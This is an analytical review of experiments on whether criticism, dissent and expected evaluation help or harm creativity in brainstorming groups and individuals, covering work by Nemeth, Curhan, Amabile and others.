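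Lehrer also wrote that debaters each came up with seven more ideas after the session, while everyone else came up with three. The working paper reports 2.06 per debater and 1.68 per brainstormer. Multiplying these by the four people in a group doesn't produce his numbers either, because brainstormers were much closer to debaters than to people with minimal instructions.

Lehrer may have used another version of the data. Scott Berkun, a critic of his article, gives averages of 28.4 ideas for debate and 24.5 for brainstorming, which aren't in the working paper's tables. But different averages would not necessarily support the popular claim. Feinberg and Nemeth write that the two conditions in the 2004 article did not statistically differ, and Nemeth was an author of both papers.

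Later accounts made stronger claims. Overcoming Bias' *Ideals Can Conflict* quotes Lehrer's figure, calls the evidence against the usual advice robust, and asks why people resist it. SmartBrief adds that ideas from critical groups are more likely to be practical, but Nemeth and colleagues had no data on practicality because nobody rated the ideas.

The description "the most creative by far" has the same problem. The experiment counted ideas, so a proposal to add bus lanes counted as much as one new to traffic planners. Diehl and Stroebe had already argued that the number of good ideas is the appropriate measure, since people brainstorm to find good ideas. A simple count would miss any gain or loss in quality, including a loss that might occur if members of debate groups stuck to ideas they could easily defend.

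### Why might an invitation to criticize help?

Nemeth and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the debate groups' performance. The first is that permission to criticize reduces the fear of judgment, and the second, which they prefer, is that competing views stimulate thought. These two ideas led them to run the experiment. The third is that people find it liberating to do something they normally consider rude.

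The study can't show which of these explanations is right, since it didn't measure how afraid people were or how much they disagreed. One result is weak evidence against the idea that debate removed fear. In Berkeley, members of debate groups reported keeping to themselves more of the ideas they had during the discussion than members of minimal groups did. People who had lost their fear of criticism might be expected to hold back less. But the debate groups may also have had more ideas and too few turns to share them, which would fit Diehl and Stroebe's findings about waiting.

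The preferred explanation requires that people actually disagreed, and there is no evidence of how often they did. The researchers reported each group's ideas but no count of critical remarks. If the students were too polite to follow the instruction, similar results would be weak evidence about the effects of criticism. Product Talk's *Brainstorming* raises a related doubt about the groups with minimal instructions, since nobody knows how freely they criticized one another, if at all.

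Nemeth and colleagues also say that they want people to voice real differences, not to argue for the sake of it or play devil's advocate. But an instruction to criticize may produce the dutiful objections they want to exclude. If so, the experiment could have underestimated the value of real disagreement.

Two weeks after Lehrer's article, Scott Berkun defended Osborn on several grounds in *In Defense of Brainstorming*. He objects to the label "debate" because the researchers also advised those groups to produce many ideas and speak freely, and he thinks the condition should have been called "brainstorming with debate". He is right, and because the study compares two versions of brainstorming, it can't show that debate works better than brainstorming as a whole.

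The debate groups were allowed to criticize while they were still producing ideas, and they produced no fewer. Osborn only wanted to postpone criticism, as Berkun points out, but that doesn't explain this result.

He also complains that the groups were strangers with no leader and no training, and compares this to judging brain surgery by letting undergraduates operate. The comparison between conditions was fair, because the debate groups had no training either. But Osborn's rule might need a skilled leader to work, in which case untrained groups would show less of its benefit. The effect of friendship is harder to predict, because colleagues who trust one another may take criticism better than strangers do, or may be more willing to say something hurtful.

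### The same problem with ratings of quality

Feinberg and Nemeth ran the closest follow-up, with 141 students at a West Coast university. They again gave groups 20 minutes to solve traffic problems in the Bay Area, but this time each group had three people talking and an assistant who posed as a student and wrote down the ideas. Two raters, who didn't know which instructions the group had received, now scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and again for feasibility. An idea's creativity rating was the average of its originality and feasibility scores.

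The main purpose was to test whether creativity suffers when people think of brainstorming advice as rules. Some groups received a sheet headed "Brainstorming Rules" and others one headed "Brainstorming Suggestions". The first line of each sheet told people either to debate and even criticize one another's ideas or not to. The other three lines always asked people to suggest wild ideas, produce a large number of ideas, and build on the ideas of others. This makes the comparison cleaner than in 2004, when the brainstorming instructions didn't mention building on ideas.

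| | Told to criticize | Told not to criticize |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 41.06 | 45.82 |
| Average creativity of all ideas | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| Average creativity of the group's three best ideas | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Ideas in the top 2 percent, all groups together | 15 | 13 |

Groups with instructions to criticize had about 10 percent fewer ideas, but the difference was not significant. The quality scores were almost identical. Criticism did not lead to more creative ideas, contrary to Feinberg and Nemeth's prediction. The heading on the sheet seems to have mattered more. The three best ideas averaged 3.76 in groups with "suggestions" and 3.60 in groups with "rules", a difference that was just significant (p = .04). Neither differed significantly from groups that received no special instructions.

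The direct test of criticism therefore leaned toward Nemeth in the first experiment and toward Osborn in the second. The effects on the number of ideas were about d = 0.3 in favor of criticism and d = 0.5 against it. Weighting them by the number of groups gives an average of almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.4 in each direction. A moderate effect is still possible, but neither experiment gives much reason to expect a large one.

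Groups of three in the later study produced about twice as many ideas as groups of four in the earlier one, on the same problem and in the same time. The assistant who kept the list in the later study may have written faster than the student assigned the job in the earlier one, or counted more of the suggestions as separate ideas. The number of ideas recorded evidently depends a good deal on who keeps the list. A participant struggling to keep up with a heated exchange could miss ideas, which would make debate look less productive than it was.

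The follow-up also came from Nemeth's laboratory. It is reassuring that she reported a result that didn't favor her view, but a replication by independent researchers would be better evidence. The replication would need many more groups, ratings of the ideas, and recordings that show how much people criticized.

### Cooperative and competitive groups

If criticism helps some groups and harms others, an average effect near zero could hide both effects. Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (2021) proposed in *Cooperative Criticism* that the outcome depends on whether people think they share the same goals. People who do can take an objection as help, but rivals may take it as an attack, and the resulting conflict may make both sides less creative.

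The researchers also tested this outside the laboratory. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was planning a large development around Kendall Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and local people were arguing about gentrification, commercial building and affordable housing for graduate students. The researchers recruited more than 400 residents, local workers, students, staff and alumni who had attended public meetings about the project. The participants worked in 100 small groups, each with 20 minutes to think of ideas that would go to the planners. Unlike students asked to list uses for a brick, they had opinions about the problem and a reason to care what happened to their suggestions.

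Walsh gives the wording of the instructions in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* About half the groups heard that experts have long considered criticism bad for brainstorming and that they should be careful not to criticize anyone else's ideas. The others heard that, contrary to conventional wisdom, most recent studies suggest they should "feel free to criticize each other's ideas". The second instruction is milder than Nemeth's because it permits criticism without telling people they should criticize.

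The researchers also made the setting either cooperative or competitive. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism*, cooperative groups learned that the planning committee would see all their ideas, whatever their merit. Competitive groups learned that they would have to choose their best idea, which would take priority over the others.

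In cooperative groups, permission to criticize led to 16 percent more ideas, and urban planning experts rated the ideas as 17 percent more creative. In competitive groups, it led to 16 percent fewer ideas and 23 percent lower creativity ratings. Cooperative groups with permission to criticize did best overall.

The percentages for creativity are harder to interpret than those for the number of ideas. A half-point rise on a rating scale is a 17 percent increase from a score of 3 but a 25 percent increase from a score of 2. Still, the number of ideas and their rated creativity moved in the same direction, so the groups didn't improve one at the expense of the other.

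The results for the two settings roughly cancel out, so an experimenter who ignored the setting might have found that criticism hardly changed the number of ideas. That was the result in both traffic experiments. But the setting doesn't explain why the small differences in those experiments went in opposite directions. The groups in both had no instructions to select a winner, and their members weren't given opposing interests, so both experiments should count as cooperative by Curhan's standard. Criticism should have helped in both, yet Feinberg and Nemeth's groups had somewhat fewer ideas when instructed to criticize. Chance could explain that, as could the difference between permitting groups to criticize and instructing them to.

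Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation research you can use* describes what the researchers found in transcripts of the sessions. In competitive groups, criticism was associated with more conflict, and conflict with less creativity. In cooperative groups, criticism was associated with greater creativity and had no link to conflict. These findings fit the theory, and they are valuable because Nemeth and colleagues had no comparable record of what people said. They are weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions, however, because the researchers could randomly assign permission to criticize but not the amount of conflict. A group might have had more criticism, more conflict and fewer ideas simply because one member was quarrelsome.

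### What made the competitive groups different?

The label "competitive" suggests that members of the groups in that setting saw one another as opponents. These groups also had to pick a best idea, and this extra task could have changed the effect of criticism even among people who wanted the same outcome.

If a group has to choose between a playground and a night bus, pointing out that the bus would be expensive makes it less likely to be chosen, so the person who suggested it has a reason to argue back. In a cooperative group the same remark harms nobody, because the planners will see the bus idea anyway. Permission to criticize might also lead the competitive group to begin choosing early, leaving less time for new ideas. Rietzschel's talking groups already worked more slowly when they knew that they would have to select their favorites, even though he had told everyone to follow Osborn's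 rules.

This affects how the finding applies to working groups, most of which eventually have to settle on something, even when their members get along and want the project to succeed. If the need to choose makes criticism harmful, these groups resemble the competitive ones, and the condition in which criticism helped is rather unusual. If opposing interests make it harmful, many working groups can safely criticize from the start.

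A second experiment favors the opposing-interests explanation. Participants read, from the union's point of view, about a wage dispute in which the union and management disagreed about whether the company's profits would rise. They then imagined a brainstorming session with either another union member or a representative of management. Some learned that the other person had criticized their proposal. All participants then suggested ways to settle the dispute.

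The researchers looked for one kind of solution, a contract whose terms depend on what happens later. For example, workers could get a 9 percent raise if profits rise and a 3 percent raise if profits fall. Both sides can accept such a deal because each expects its own forecast to come true. Such contracts are a good test of creativity in that few people think of them immediately, but they are only one of many ways to be creative in a negotiation.

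People who imagined working with another union member were about twice as likely to suggest such a contract if that person had criticized them. With a management representative, criticism made them somewhat less likely to suggest it. The experiment used the same criticism in both cases, so the result can't be due to union colleagues phrasing their objections more kindly. That could have explained the Cambridge results, because people there chose their own words.

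It also involved no choice of a best idea, so the need to choose can't explain its pattern. The two experiments lend each other some support because they created competition in different ways. But reading that an imaginary manager has criticized one's proposal is very different from hearing a neighbor criticize it in public. The same team also ran both experiments, so the second is not an independent replication.

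Curhan advises reminding people of what they have in common before inviting criticism, and banning criticism if no such reminder would be believable. MIT Sloan's *Does criticism help or hinder creativity in brainstorming?* (2020) likewise suggests that managers frame the session around interests the whole group shares. This advice is reasonable, but the field experiment didn't directly test whether reminding a divided group of its common goals makes criticism useful.

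### Criticism as a separate step

In all these experiments, people who were criticized had to keep producing ideas in front of their critics. Tanaka, Sakamoto and Sonehara (2015), in *The Effects of Criticism on Creative Ideation*, removed almost all social contact by dividing the work among 238 anonymous people in Japan, who took part through a website and never met. The question they worked on was how to reduce the harm that misinformation does to internet users.

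First, 21 people wrote three ideas each, giving 63 starting ideas. Other participants then criticized these ideas by completing a sentence that began "The problem of this idea is that" and ended by saying that the idea would therefore have difficulty reducing the harm. This format steered critics toward giving a reason and away from commenting on the author. New participants saw each idea with its criticism and wrote an improved idea. The original authors had finished by then and never saw the criticism.

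For comparison, the researchers ran a version without criticism. In that version, the second set of people added more ideas, and the third set combined two randomly chosen ideas into a new one, in line with Osborn's advice to build on what others have said. Raters who didn't know which version an idea came from scored the results of both on seven-point scales for novelty and practicality.

| | With criticism | Combining ideas instead |
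|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.97 | 4.08 |
| Practicality | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Minutes per idea | 8.75 | 9.60 |
| Length in Japanese characters | 166 | 181 |

Ideas written in response to criticism were significantly more practical (d ≈ 0.3). The differences in novelty, time and length were not significant.

This comparison leaves it uncertain whether criticism caused the difference. People in one version revised a single idea, while people in the other had to combine two ideas that might have been unrelated. A plan that combines school lessons with a new browser warning could easily look less practical than either one alone. The researchers could have avoided this problem by asking some people to improve a single idea without seeing criticism. They also had no ratings of the 63 starting ideas, so the experiment can't show that the revised ideas were better than the originals.

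As in the traffic study, the analysis treated related results as independent. Most people wrote three of the final ideas, so a practical-minded person would have raised the score three times. The effect on practicality would remain statistically significant after a modest correction for this, but it would become borderline if the correlation between one person's ideas were about 0.5.

The experiment can't show whether criticism makes people produce fewer ideas, because everyone had to write three. Tanaka and colleagues used speed and length as substitutes, but a long idea written quickly may just be careless. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't contradict Osborn, since no one had to criticize and create at the same time. The people revising the ideas had no pride invested in them, so they could treat an objection purely as information about what to fix. An author who reads the same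 objection to her own idea also has to deal with the disappointment.

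## Experiments with a dissenting group member

Nemeth expected debate to help because of earlier experiments in which the researchers did not ask anyone to criticize. In these experiments, one or two members of a group gave a different answer from the rest and kept giving it. The researchers looked at how the others thought, especially whether they found answers that nobody had suggested.

### Why a wrong answer might help

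This research grew out of work by the social psychologist Serge Moscovici, who wanted to know how people with neither numbers nor authority persuade others. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes one of his first experiments, from 1969. Groups of six judged the color of blue slides, and two of the six were confederates who secretly worked for the researchers. When the confederates called every slide green, the other four people said "green" in 8.42 percent of their answers, compared with 0.25 percent for people who judged privately without confederates. When the confederates said "green" only two thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25 percent, not significantly above the baseline. So a minority had some influence, but only if it was persistent. A majority had much more influence in a 1976 experiment, where the others answered "green" about 10 percent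 of the time with two persistent confederates and about 40 percent of the time with four.

Nemeth was more interested in the other ideas people had after hearing a dissenter than in whether they adopted the dissenter's answer. Nemeth and colleagues assume that any disagreement makes people think more about an issue, but that the kind of thinking depends on who disagrees.

People who disagree with a majority tend to assume that the majority is right, and they fear its disapproval if they hold out. This is stressful, and stress narrows attention. They therefore look at the problem from the majority's perspective and search for information that supports its view, which Nemeth calls convergent thinking, and they often end up agreeing.

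A minority is less threatening because most people assume it is wrong and can do little to them, which should also make it easy to ignore. But Feinberg and Nemeth argue that if the dissenter persists, the others start to wonder why anyone would risk rejection for such a view. Looking for an explanation leads them to consider the question from several sides, and they may notice possibilities that neither they nor the dissenter had thought of. This is why Nemeth (2010), in *Minority Influence Theory*, holds that dissenters stimulate creative thought "even when they are wrong".

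There is probably a limit to how wrong a dissenter can be and still prompt original thinking. Butera and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which some participants learned beforehand that the task involved optical illusions. These participants could attribute the minority's disagreement to error, and the minority had no influence on them. The experiment measured persuasion, not originality, but people who can dismiss a dissenter as confused have little reason to think about her view.

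### Hidden figures, colors and anagrams

*Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence* (Nemeth and Wachtler, 1983) was the first direct test of the theory. Participants saw a simple figure next to six more complicated drawings and had to find every drawing that contained it. Three of the six did, one fairly obviously and the other two in ways that were hard to spot.

People worked in groups of six that included four, two or no confederates. The confederates all named the obvious drawing and one of the difficult ones. Their choice of the difficult drawing was right in some groups and wrong in others.

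Participants copied the confederates' two answers more often when the confederates were in the majority. When the confederates were in the minority, participants more often found drawings that the confederates had not named. Exposure to a minority increased the number of correct new answers but not incorrect ones, so participants were not simply guessing more freely or giving odd answers to set themselves apart. This pattern held whether or not the confederates had been right.

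In a group of six with two confederates, each participant had three companions who were also looking for the figure, but with four confederates she had only one. This complicates the comparison, because some of the new answers may have come from the other participants and not from the dissent.

Nemeth and Kwan (1985) tested originality more directly. Their participants heard either a majority or a minority call blue stimuli green, and then gave associations to the words "blue" and "green". Those who had heard a minority gave more associations, and rarer ones, than those who had heard a majority. Smith (1996) reports in *Minority Influence, Attitude Change, and Divergent Thinking* that they also did better than a control group that had not done the color task. After the first association, people who had heard a majority gave more conventional associations than the control group.

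That last result suggests that dissent from a minority widens thought, while dissent from a majority narrows it. Doing the color task can't by itself explain the originality of responses in the minority condition, since people in the majority condition did the task too. But the number of associations and their originality are hard to separate. People usually name the obvious associations first, so a longer list is likely to include rarer words. Coming up with unusual associations to "blue" is also not the same as solving a problem.

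In 1987 Nemeth and Kwan used anagrams, which have correct answers and allow several strategies, such as reading the letters forward or backward. People who had seen a minority use a particular strategy used all the strategies themselves and found more correct words. People who had seen a majority use it relied on that strategy at the expense of the others and found about as many words as a control group.

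The anagram experiment is the most informative of the three about criticism. People did not improve when a majority showed them a new method, so the information alone might not explain why they did better when a dissenter showed them one. The comparison with the control group also matters because a group deciding whether to welcome a dissenter needs to know whether it would do better with one than without one, not how it would do against a hostile majority.

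### Replications and discussions between real opponents

Other researchers have confirmed parts of this. Nemeth and colleagues write that De Dreu and De Vries corroborated the finding on originality in 1993. *Minority influence and argument generation* reports two experiments in which people read a text presenting a minority's position and then listed arguments about the issue within a time limit. They listed no more arguments than a control group (fluency), but their arguments covered a wider range (flexibility). In the second experiment, some people first spent 45 minutes in a dark, soundproof room, which was meant to reduce their mental effort, and the wider range appeared there as well.

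Martin and Hewstone's *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving* reports findings that went against Nemeth's theory in at least one respect. Participants were given a problem and one of three solutions, one of which experts would consider the best. They then tackled a second problem with a similar structure, so they could reuse the solution they had read.

A famous result from Moscovici also failed to hold up. In 1980 he and Personnaz reported that a minority who called a blue slide green changed even the afterimage that people saw when the slide disappeared. Of two replications in the same journal issue, one found the effect with majorities as well, and the other found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Later experiments by Martin had similar results. Butera and colleagues conclude that a strange answer probably just makes people look more closely at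 the slide, whoever gives it. This doesn't refute Nemeth, who used different measures and did find that minorities and majorities had different effects. But it is a reason to be cautious about small laboratory effects that depend on actors misnaming colors.

Scripted confederates also can't explain themselves or respond to what others say. Smith describes an experiment she ran with Tindale and Dugoni in which groups of five discussed whether English should be the official language of the United States. Some groups were unanimous, and others had one or two members who disagreed. Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts alone. Those from groups with a minority wrote more, including more arguments against their own position.

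They had just heard such arguments, however, so they may only have been remembering them. The researchers compared each person's list with a transcript of the discussion and counted only the thoughts that nobody had said aloud. People exposed to a minority had more new arguments for their own side, but no more against it. Smith suggests that they were thinking of replies or preparing to defend themselves.

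A person who responds to an objection by inventing five new defenses would score well on fluency, but hasn't considered the question from several sides. Participants did seem more open-minded about same-sex marriage, an issue their groups had not discussed. Those exposed to a dissenting minority listed more thoughts about it, and the additional thoughts went against their own position. Smith regards this as the study's most straightforward evidence for Nemeth's theory. Perhaps disagreement broadens people's thinking most on issues where they don't have to defend their position.

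Research on group decisions provides some independent support for the claim that a wrong dissenter can help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave group members different information, so that they could identify the best option only by pooling what they knew. Groups whose members all favored the same inferior option at the start hardly ever found the best one. Groups that initially disagreed found it significantly more often, even when no member had favored it, mainly because they discussed the options more intensively. They did better still when a member had favored the best option from the start.

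But it made no difference whether one person disagreed with the rest or all the members disagreed with one another. This result doesn't fit well with a theory specifically about dissenting minorities. A simpler explanation would be that groups that agree stop talking too soon.

### The devil's advocate

If disagreement is useful, an organization might create it by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against whatever the group favors. Nemeth doubts that this works as well as real dissent. Her experiments on the question are the closest this line of research comes to testing organized criticism.

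In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes the design of one such experiment. Each participant considered a case in which someone might receive compensation, and saw arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to other participants. Two of these others agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for high compensation. When B argued for high compensation, some participants believed that B really held this view, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers noted which were the participants' own and which paraphrased the materials or other people.

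*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) summarizes an earlier finding that the devil's advocate mainly led people to shore up the view they already held. Because the devil's advocate made the same arguments as the authentic dissenter, people must have been reacting to why the person was arguing, not to how well.

In their own experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers measured the quantity and quality of solutions, which for a workplace problem is much closer to creativity than a list of thoughts. They compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate:

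- one whose real opinion nobody knew
- one who was known to disagree with the position she had to argue
- one who was known to believe it

The authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate. The third comparison is the most surprising, since that advocate was arguing for something she believed and the others knew it. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. That explains the second advocate's failure better than the third's, because the third was not pretending.

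A more likely reason is that people learn less from an objection when the objector was appointed. When a colleague objects unprompted, at some risk to herself, the others learn that she found the problem serious enough to mention. If the chair told her to object, they know she would have criticized any proposal. They don't need to ask why she is taking the risk, and that question is supposed to be what makes people think. The same could apply to review committees and to teams assigned to attack a plan, even when their members believe their own criticisms.

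These findings concern what listeners believe about the critic, since the "authentic" dissenter in the compensation case was as fictional as the devil's advocate. A study by Van Dyne and Saavedra (1996) suggests that secretly appointing a dissenter can work in practice. According to De Dreu and Beersma's review of dissent in organizations, the researchers followed existing groups over time and privately told some members to take a deviant position. Groups with such a member produced more creative ideas than groups without one. The dissenters found the role stressful, though their colleagues rated them relatively well. An organization that routinely planted dissenters would presumably lose the benefit once people found out.

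Devil's advocates may still be better than no dissent at all. De Dreu and Beersma cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk, which concluded that devil's advocates improve group decisions by making members question their assumptions. This is compatible with Nemeth's results because Schwenk measured decision quality. A group choosing among existing plans benefits from learning the flaws in each, even if the criticism gives nobody a new idea.

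Changing the whole group's norms may work better than appointing one person to dissent. Nemeth and colleagues cite experiments by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) in which a norm of criticism, but not a norm of consensus, improved group decisions. Groups with the critical norm placed more value on information that only some members had.

### From dissent to innovation

New ideas are of little use to an organization unless it carries them out. De Dreu and West (2001) proposed that dissent makes a team more original, but that the team must also drop the useless ideas and put the promising ones into practice. They expected teams to do this when members participate in decisions, meaning that they interact a lot and share information and influence.

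De Dreu and Beersma conducted two studies of dissent and innovation in work teams. The first covered 21 self-managed teams at a Dutch parcel service, and the second covered 28 teams in fields such as consulting, health care and manufacturing. Team members filled in questionnaires about dissent and participation in decisions. To measure innovation, the researchers interviewed the teams' coaches in the first study and gave questionnaires to supervisors in the second. In both studies, teams with more dissent were more innovative, especially if their members participated more in decisions.

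Having a different person report innovation was sensible, because a team member who is happy with her team might rate it too highly on every measure. But the researchers did not assign teams to have dissent. A team that tries many new things has more to disagree about, so innovation could cause dissent as well as result from it. Samples of 21 and 28 teams are also small for detecting whether one factor changes the effect of another, although finding the same pattern twice makes chance a less likely explanation.

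A later review, *The creating force of minority dissent* (2008), argues that dissent leads to creativity when the majority is motivated to think carefully and its members care about the group's interests as well as their own. The second condition resembles the finding by Curhan and colleagues that permission to criticize helped cooperative groups and hurt competitive ones.

### Is dissent a kind of criticism?

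The dissenters in Nemeth's early experiments always gave an answer of their own, by saying "green" or pointing to a different drawing, and did not comment on anyone's work. A critic may only say that a proposal will fail. If people think more widely because they have a second view to compare with the first, rejection alone might not widen their thinking. A researcher could test this by having a confederate either propose an alternative or only reject the others' suggestions, with equal persistence. None of the experiments above made that comparison.

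These experiments also measured the wrong people for many practical purposes. The participants who became more original were bystanders to a disagreement about colors or shapes, and most of the group agreed with them. Somebody who has spent months on a proposal and hears it criticized has more at stake and may also be outnumbered. If three reviewers raise the same objection, the author faces a majority, and Nemeth's theory predicts that she will feel stress, think more narrowly and follow the reviewers' line of thought when she revises.

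In an experiment on abortion that Butera and colleagues describe, one participant who supported abortion rights faced three opponents in some discussions, and three supporters faced one opponent in others. The opponents were confederates whose arguments the researchers had fixed in advance. Participants later listened to a recording of the discussion and reported what they had thought and felt at the time. As the discussion went on, the negative reactions of people facing one opponent increasingly concerned the arguments, while those of people facing three increasingly concerned their relationship with the opponents. An objection that one reviewer could raise usefully may therefore be taken quite differently when several join in.

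Timing also limits the evidence that dissent experiments provide against Osborn. Participants usually heard the disagreement first and did the creative task afterwards, often alone, with nobody to object to their answers. A group could follow both Osborn's advice and Nemeth's by arguing about a problem first and then letting its members write down ideas undisturbed.

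## Experiments on individuals who expect or receive negative feedback

Experiments on individuals resemble the situation of an author facing criticism more closely than the dissent experiments do. In the older experiments, people make something alone, knowing that experts will judge it. In the newer ones, people learn that their work was poor and then have to try again.

### Waiting for the judges

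Psychologist Teresa Amabile had undergraduate women make paper collages. Some expected art experts to evaluate their work, and others expected no evaluation. Amabile and Pillemer (2012) recount in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* that judges generally rated the collages as less creative when the students had expected evaluation. Those students also reported less interest in the activity.

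One group in this 1979 experiment was an exception to the pattern. Expecting evaluation raised the ratings for students who knew that the experts would judge creativity and had received specific hints on how to make a creative collage.

Amabile's explanation is based on intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. In an open-ended task, people don't know in advance how to get a good result, so they have to explore, and they explore more when the work interests them. Expecting to be judged gives them an external reason to work, which she thinks weakens their interest. Hints give them a method, so they no longer need to explore.

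The students may also have been unsure what art experts like. People who are unsure may play it safe, and hints reduce the need to guess. Interest fell even among the students who got hints, so the hints did not work by keeping them interested. If creativity suffers because people lose interest, a critic should avoid announcing a judgment at all. But if uncertainty is the cause, it may be enough to say in advance what the judgment will be about.

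*Social Influences on Creativity* (1984), by Amabile, Phyllis Goldfarb and Shereen Brackfield, reported two further experiments, which a journal published in 1990. In one, 48 women at Brandeis University, who believed the study was about handwriting, each wrote a five-line poem beginning with the word "Joy". The experimenters told half of them that expert judges would also rate the poem's content and that a copy of the evaluation would come by mail. Ten poets later rated typed copies of all the poems.

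In the other experiment, 40 women spent 15 minutes making a collage that conveyed silliness, and half expected four artists to evaluate it immediately. The researchers also varied whether other people were around. Some of the poem writers sat in a circle of four, and some of the collage makers sat beside an uncovered one-way mirror and believed that people behind it could see them. The table gives the average creativity ratings on a 40-point scale.

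| | Poems, alone | Poems, beside others | Collages, unwatched | Collages, watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation expected | 22.5 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 20.6 |
| Evaluation expected | 17.3 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 17.4 |

Judging from the test statistics, expecting evaluation lowered creativity by about d = 1.1 for the poems and 0.85 for the collages, which are large effects. Each student made only one piece, so having fewer ideas to choose from can't explain the lower ratings. Diehl and Stroebe had found that students produce far fewer ideas when they expect judges to rate their ideas, and Amabile's results suggest that expecting evaluation can also lower the quality of a single piece of work.

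The presence of other people mattered much less. Sitting with three other writers made no difference to the poems, and being watched from behind a mirror had no significant effect. Some of the watched students had heard that the people behind the mirror were only waiting for a vision experiment, but they still felt more evaluated than students whose mirror was covered. Amabile doubts that a human audience can ever be truly neutral.

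She also concedes that the evidence for lost interest as the cause is not very convincing. The poem writers who expected evaluation were less satisfied with their poems but did not report significantly less interest or enjoyment. The collage makers who expected it felt more anxious, again without a significant loss of interest. Anxiety could have harmed their work without changing their motivation. Clumsiness alone would not explain such harm, because the technical quality of their collages stayed about the same, although in the 1979 experiment technical quality had fallen as well.

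These students received no criticism before they finished, and as far as they knew, the evaluation could be favorable. The experiments test the effect of expecting to be judged. Nemeth and colleagues pointed out that people can still expect judgment when a group bans spoken criticism.

### How far the effect extends

All the participants in these experiments by Amabile were women. *Gender Differences in the Effects of Anticipated Evaluation on Creativity* (Baer, 1997) studied 66 girls and 62 boys in the eighth grade, who wrote poems and stories for experts to judge. The girls' creativity fell markedly when they expected to be evaluated, but the boys' did not, and this difference between the sexes was significant (p = .01). One experiment with young teenagers can't establish a general difference between men and women, but it is a good reason not to assume that Amabile's results apply equally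 to everyone.

Findings also vary on how the presence of others affects creativity. Shalley (1995), in *Effects of Coaction, Expected Evaluation, and Goal-Setting on Creativity and Productivity*, found high creativity among people who worked alone, whereas Amabile's poem writers did equally well alone and beside others. Shalley's participants were highly productive when they worked alone and expected no evaluation.

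The purpose of an evaluation may also matter. Amabile and Pillemer describe an experiment by Shalley and Perry-Smith in which some participants expected an evaluation that would give them useful information about their performance, while others expected one that served only to check on them. Intrinsic motivation and creativity were both significantly higher in the first group. Because this comparison is between two kinds of evaluation, it does not show whether an informative evaluation is better than none or only less harmful than a controlling one.

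*The double-edged sword of stress*, a meta-analysis by Huang and Yu (2025), gives a better idea of the typical effect by pooling experiments in which researchers put people under stress and measured their creativity. It covered 99 experiments from about half a century, according to Asia Research News. On average, stress lowered creativity slightly (d = −0.20). Social-evaluative threat, meaning a situation in which other people might judge someone unfavorably, had an average effect of only −0.08, which was not significant. Within that category, tests significantly reduced creativity, while expected evaluation of performance tended to reduce it, but not significantly. Non-social stressors such as time pressure and physical stress lowered creativity more (d = −0.45).

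These averages are far smaller than the effects Amabile found, and sample size may explain part of the gap. In an experiment with 48 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about d = 0.6 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, only about one such experiment in ten would detect it, and its estimate would be at least about three times too large. Journals tend to prefer significant results, so small early experiments probably overstate the harm.

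The average also combines mild and severe situations. Huang and Yu counted the threatening elements in each one. Creativity fell significantly in situations with three elements and rose slightly, but not significantly, in those with only one. This is better evidence that mild threats do little harm than that they help. Amabile's students, who expected to have to read a verdict from a panel of experts, may have felt more threatened than participants in most of the other experiments.

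### Criticism from above, below and beside

People who have received feedback no longer have to imagine what the judge thinks. Researchers distinguish the sign of feedback (positive or negative) from its style (informational or controlling). Informational feedback helps someone improve, while controlling feedback pressures them to meet someone else's demands.

*Feedback valence, feedback style, task autonomy, and achievement orientation* (Zhou, 1998) used a role-playing task with 210 participants to vary whether feedback was positive or negative, the style in which it was given, and how much freedom people had in doing the work. The effects of the three factors depended on one another. People who received positive feedback in an informational style and had a lot of freedom produced the most creative ideas. A comparison of praise with criticism can't show whether the praise helped or the criticism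 hurt. Praise also may not be an honest option for a reviewer who has found a real flaw.

People may respond differently to criticism when it contains useful information. *Effects of feedback on individual creativity in social learning* reports an experiment with 125 people on a learning platform the researchers built. Feedback affected creativity partly through motivation and partly through how accurate people thought the feedback was, and informative comments changed the effect of negative feedback on both. Someone who thinks a critic has misunderstood the work has little reason to change it, even if the criticism is polite.

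In 2020 Kim and Kim proposed that the effect of negative feedback depends on who gives it, to explain why earlier studies had found that such feedback helped creativity, harmed it or made no difference. According to NYCU's *Psychological State Matters* (2020), the two pathways they distinguish come from feedback intervention theory, an account of how feedback directs attention.

On the task pathway, people who hear that their work falls short look for a better strategy. On the other pathway, which Kim and Kim call meta-processes, people feel that the feedback threatens their view of themselves. For example, a designer who hears that her packaging looks like every competitor's may ask what all those packages have in common and try something else. Or she may worry about what the remark means for her reputation, which leaves her less attention for the packaging.

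Power helps determine which of these happens. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, Kim and Kim argue that supervisors worry less about their relationship with subordinates, so they can treat subordinates' criticism as information. Subordinates have more to fear from a supervisor, and people may take criticism from a peer as an attack.

The researchers tested this with 225 employees in creative jobs at a Korean company, which Cambridge Judge Business School (2019) describes as a maker of health food. They then repeated the test in a laboratory with about 360 students at a North American university, assigned to play supervisors, subordinates or peers. In both studies, negative feedback from subordinates increased supervisors' creativity, while negative feedback from supervisors or peers reduced the recipients' creativity. Measures of the two pathways followed the predicted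 pattern.

Each study makes up for a weakness in the other. The company's supervisors already held their positions and may have been more experienced or confident than their subordinates, which could also explain why criticism helped them. Assigning the roles removes that problem, but a student who plays a supervisor for one session has hardly any power. Kim and Kim's explanation accounts for both results.

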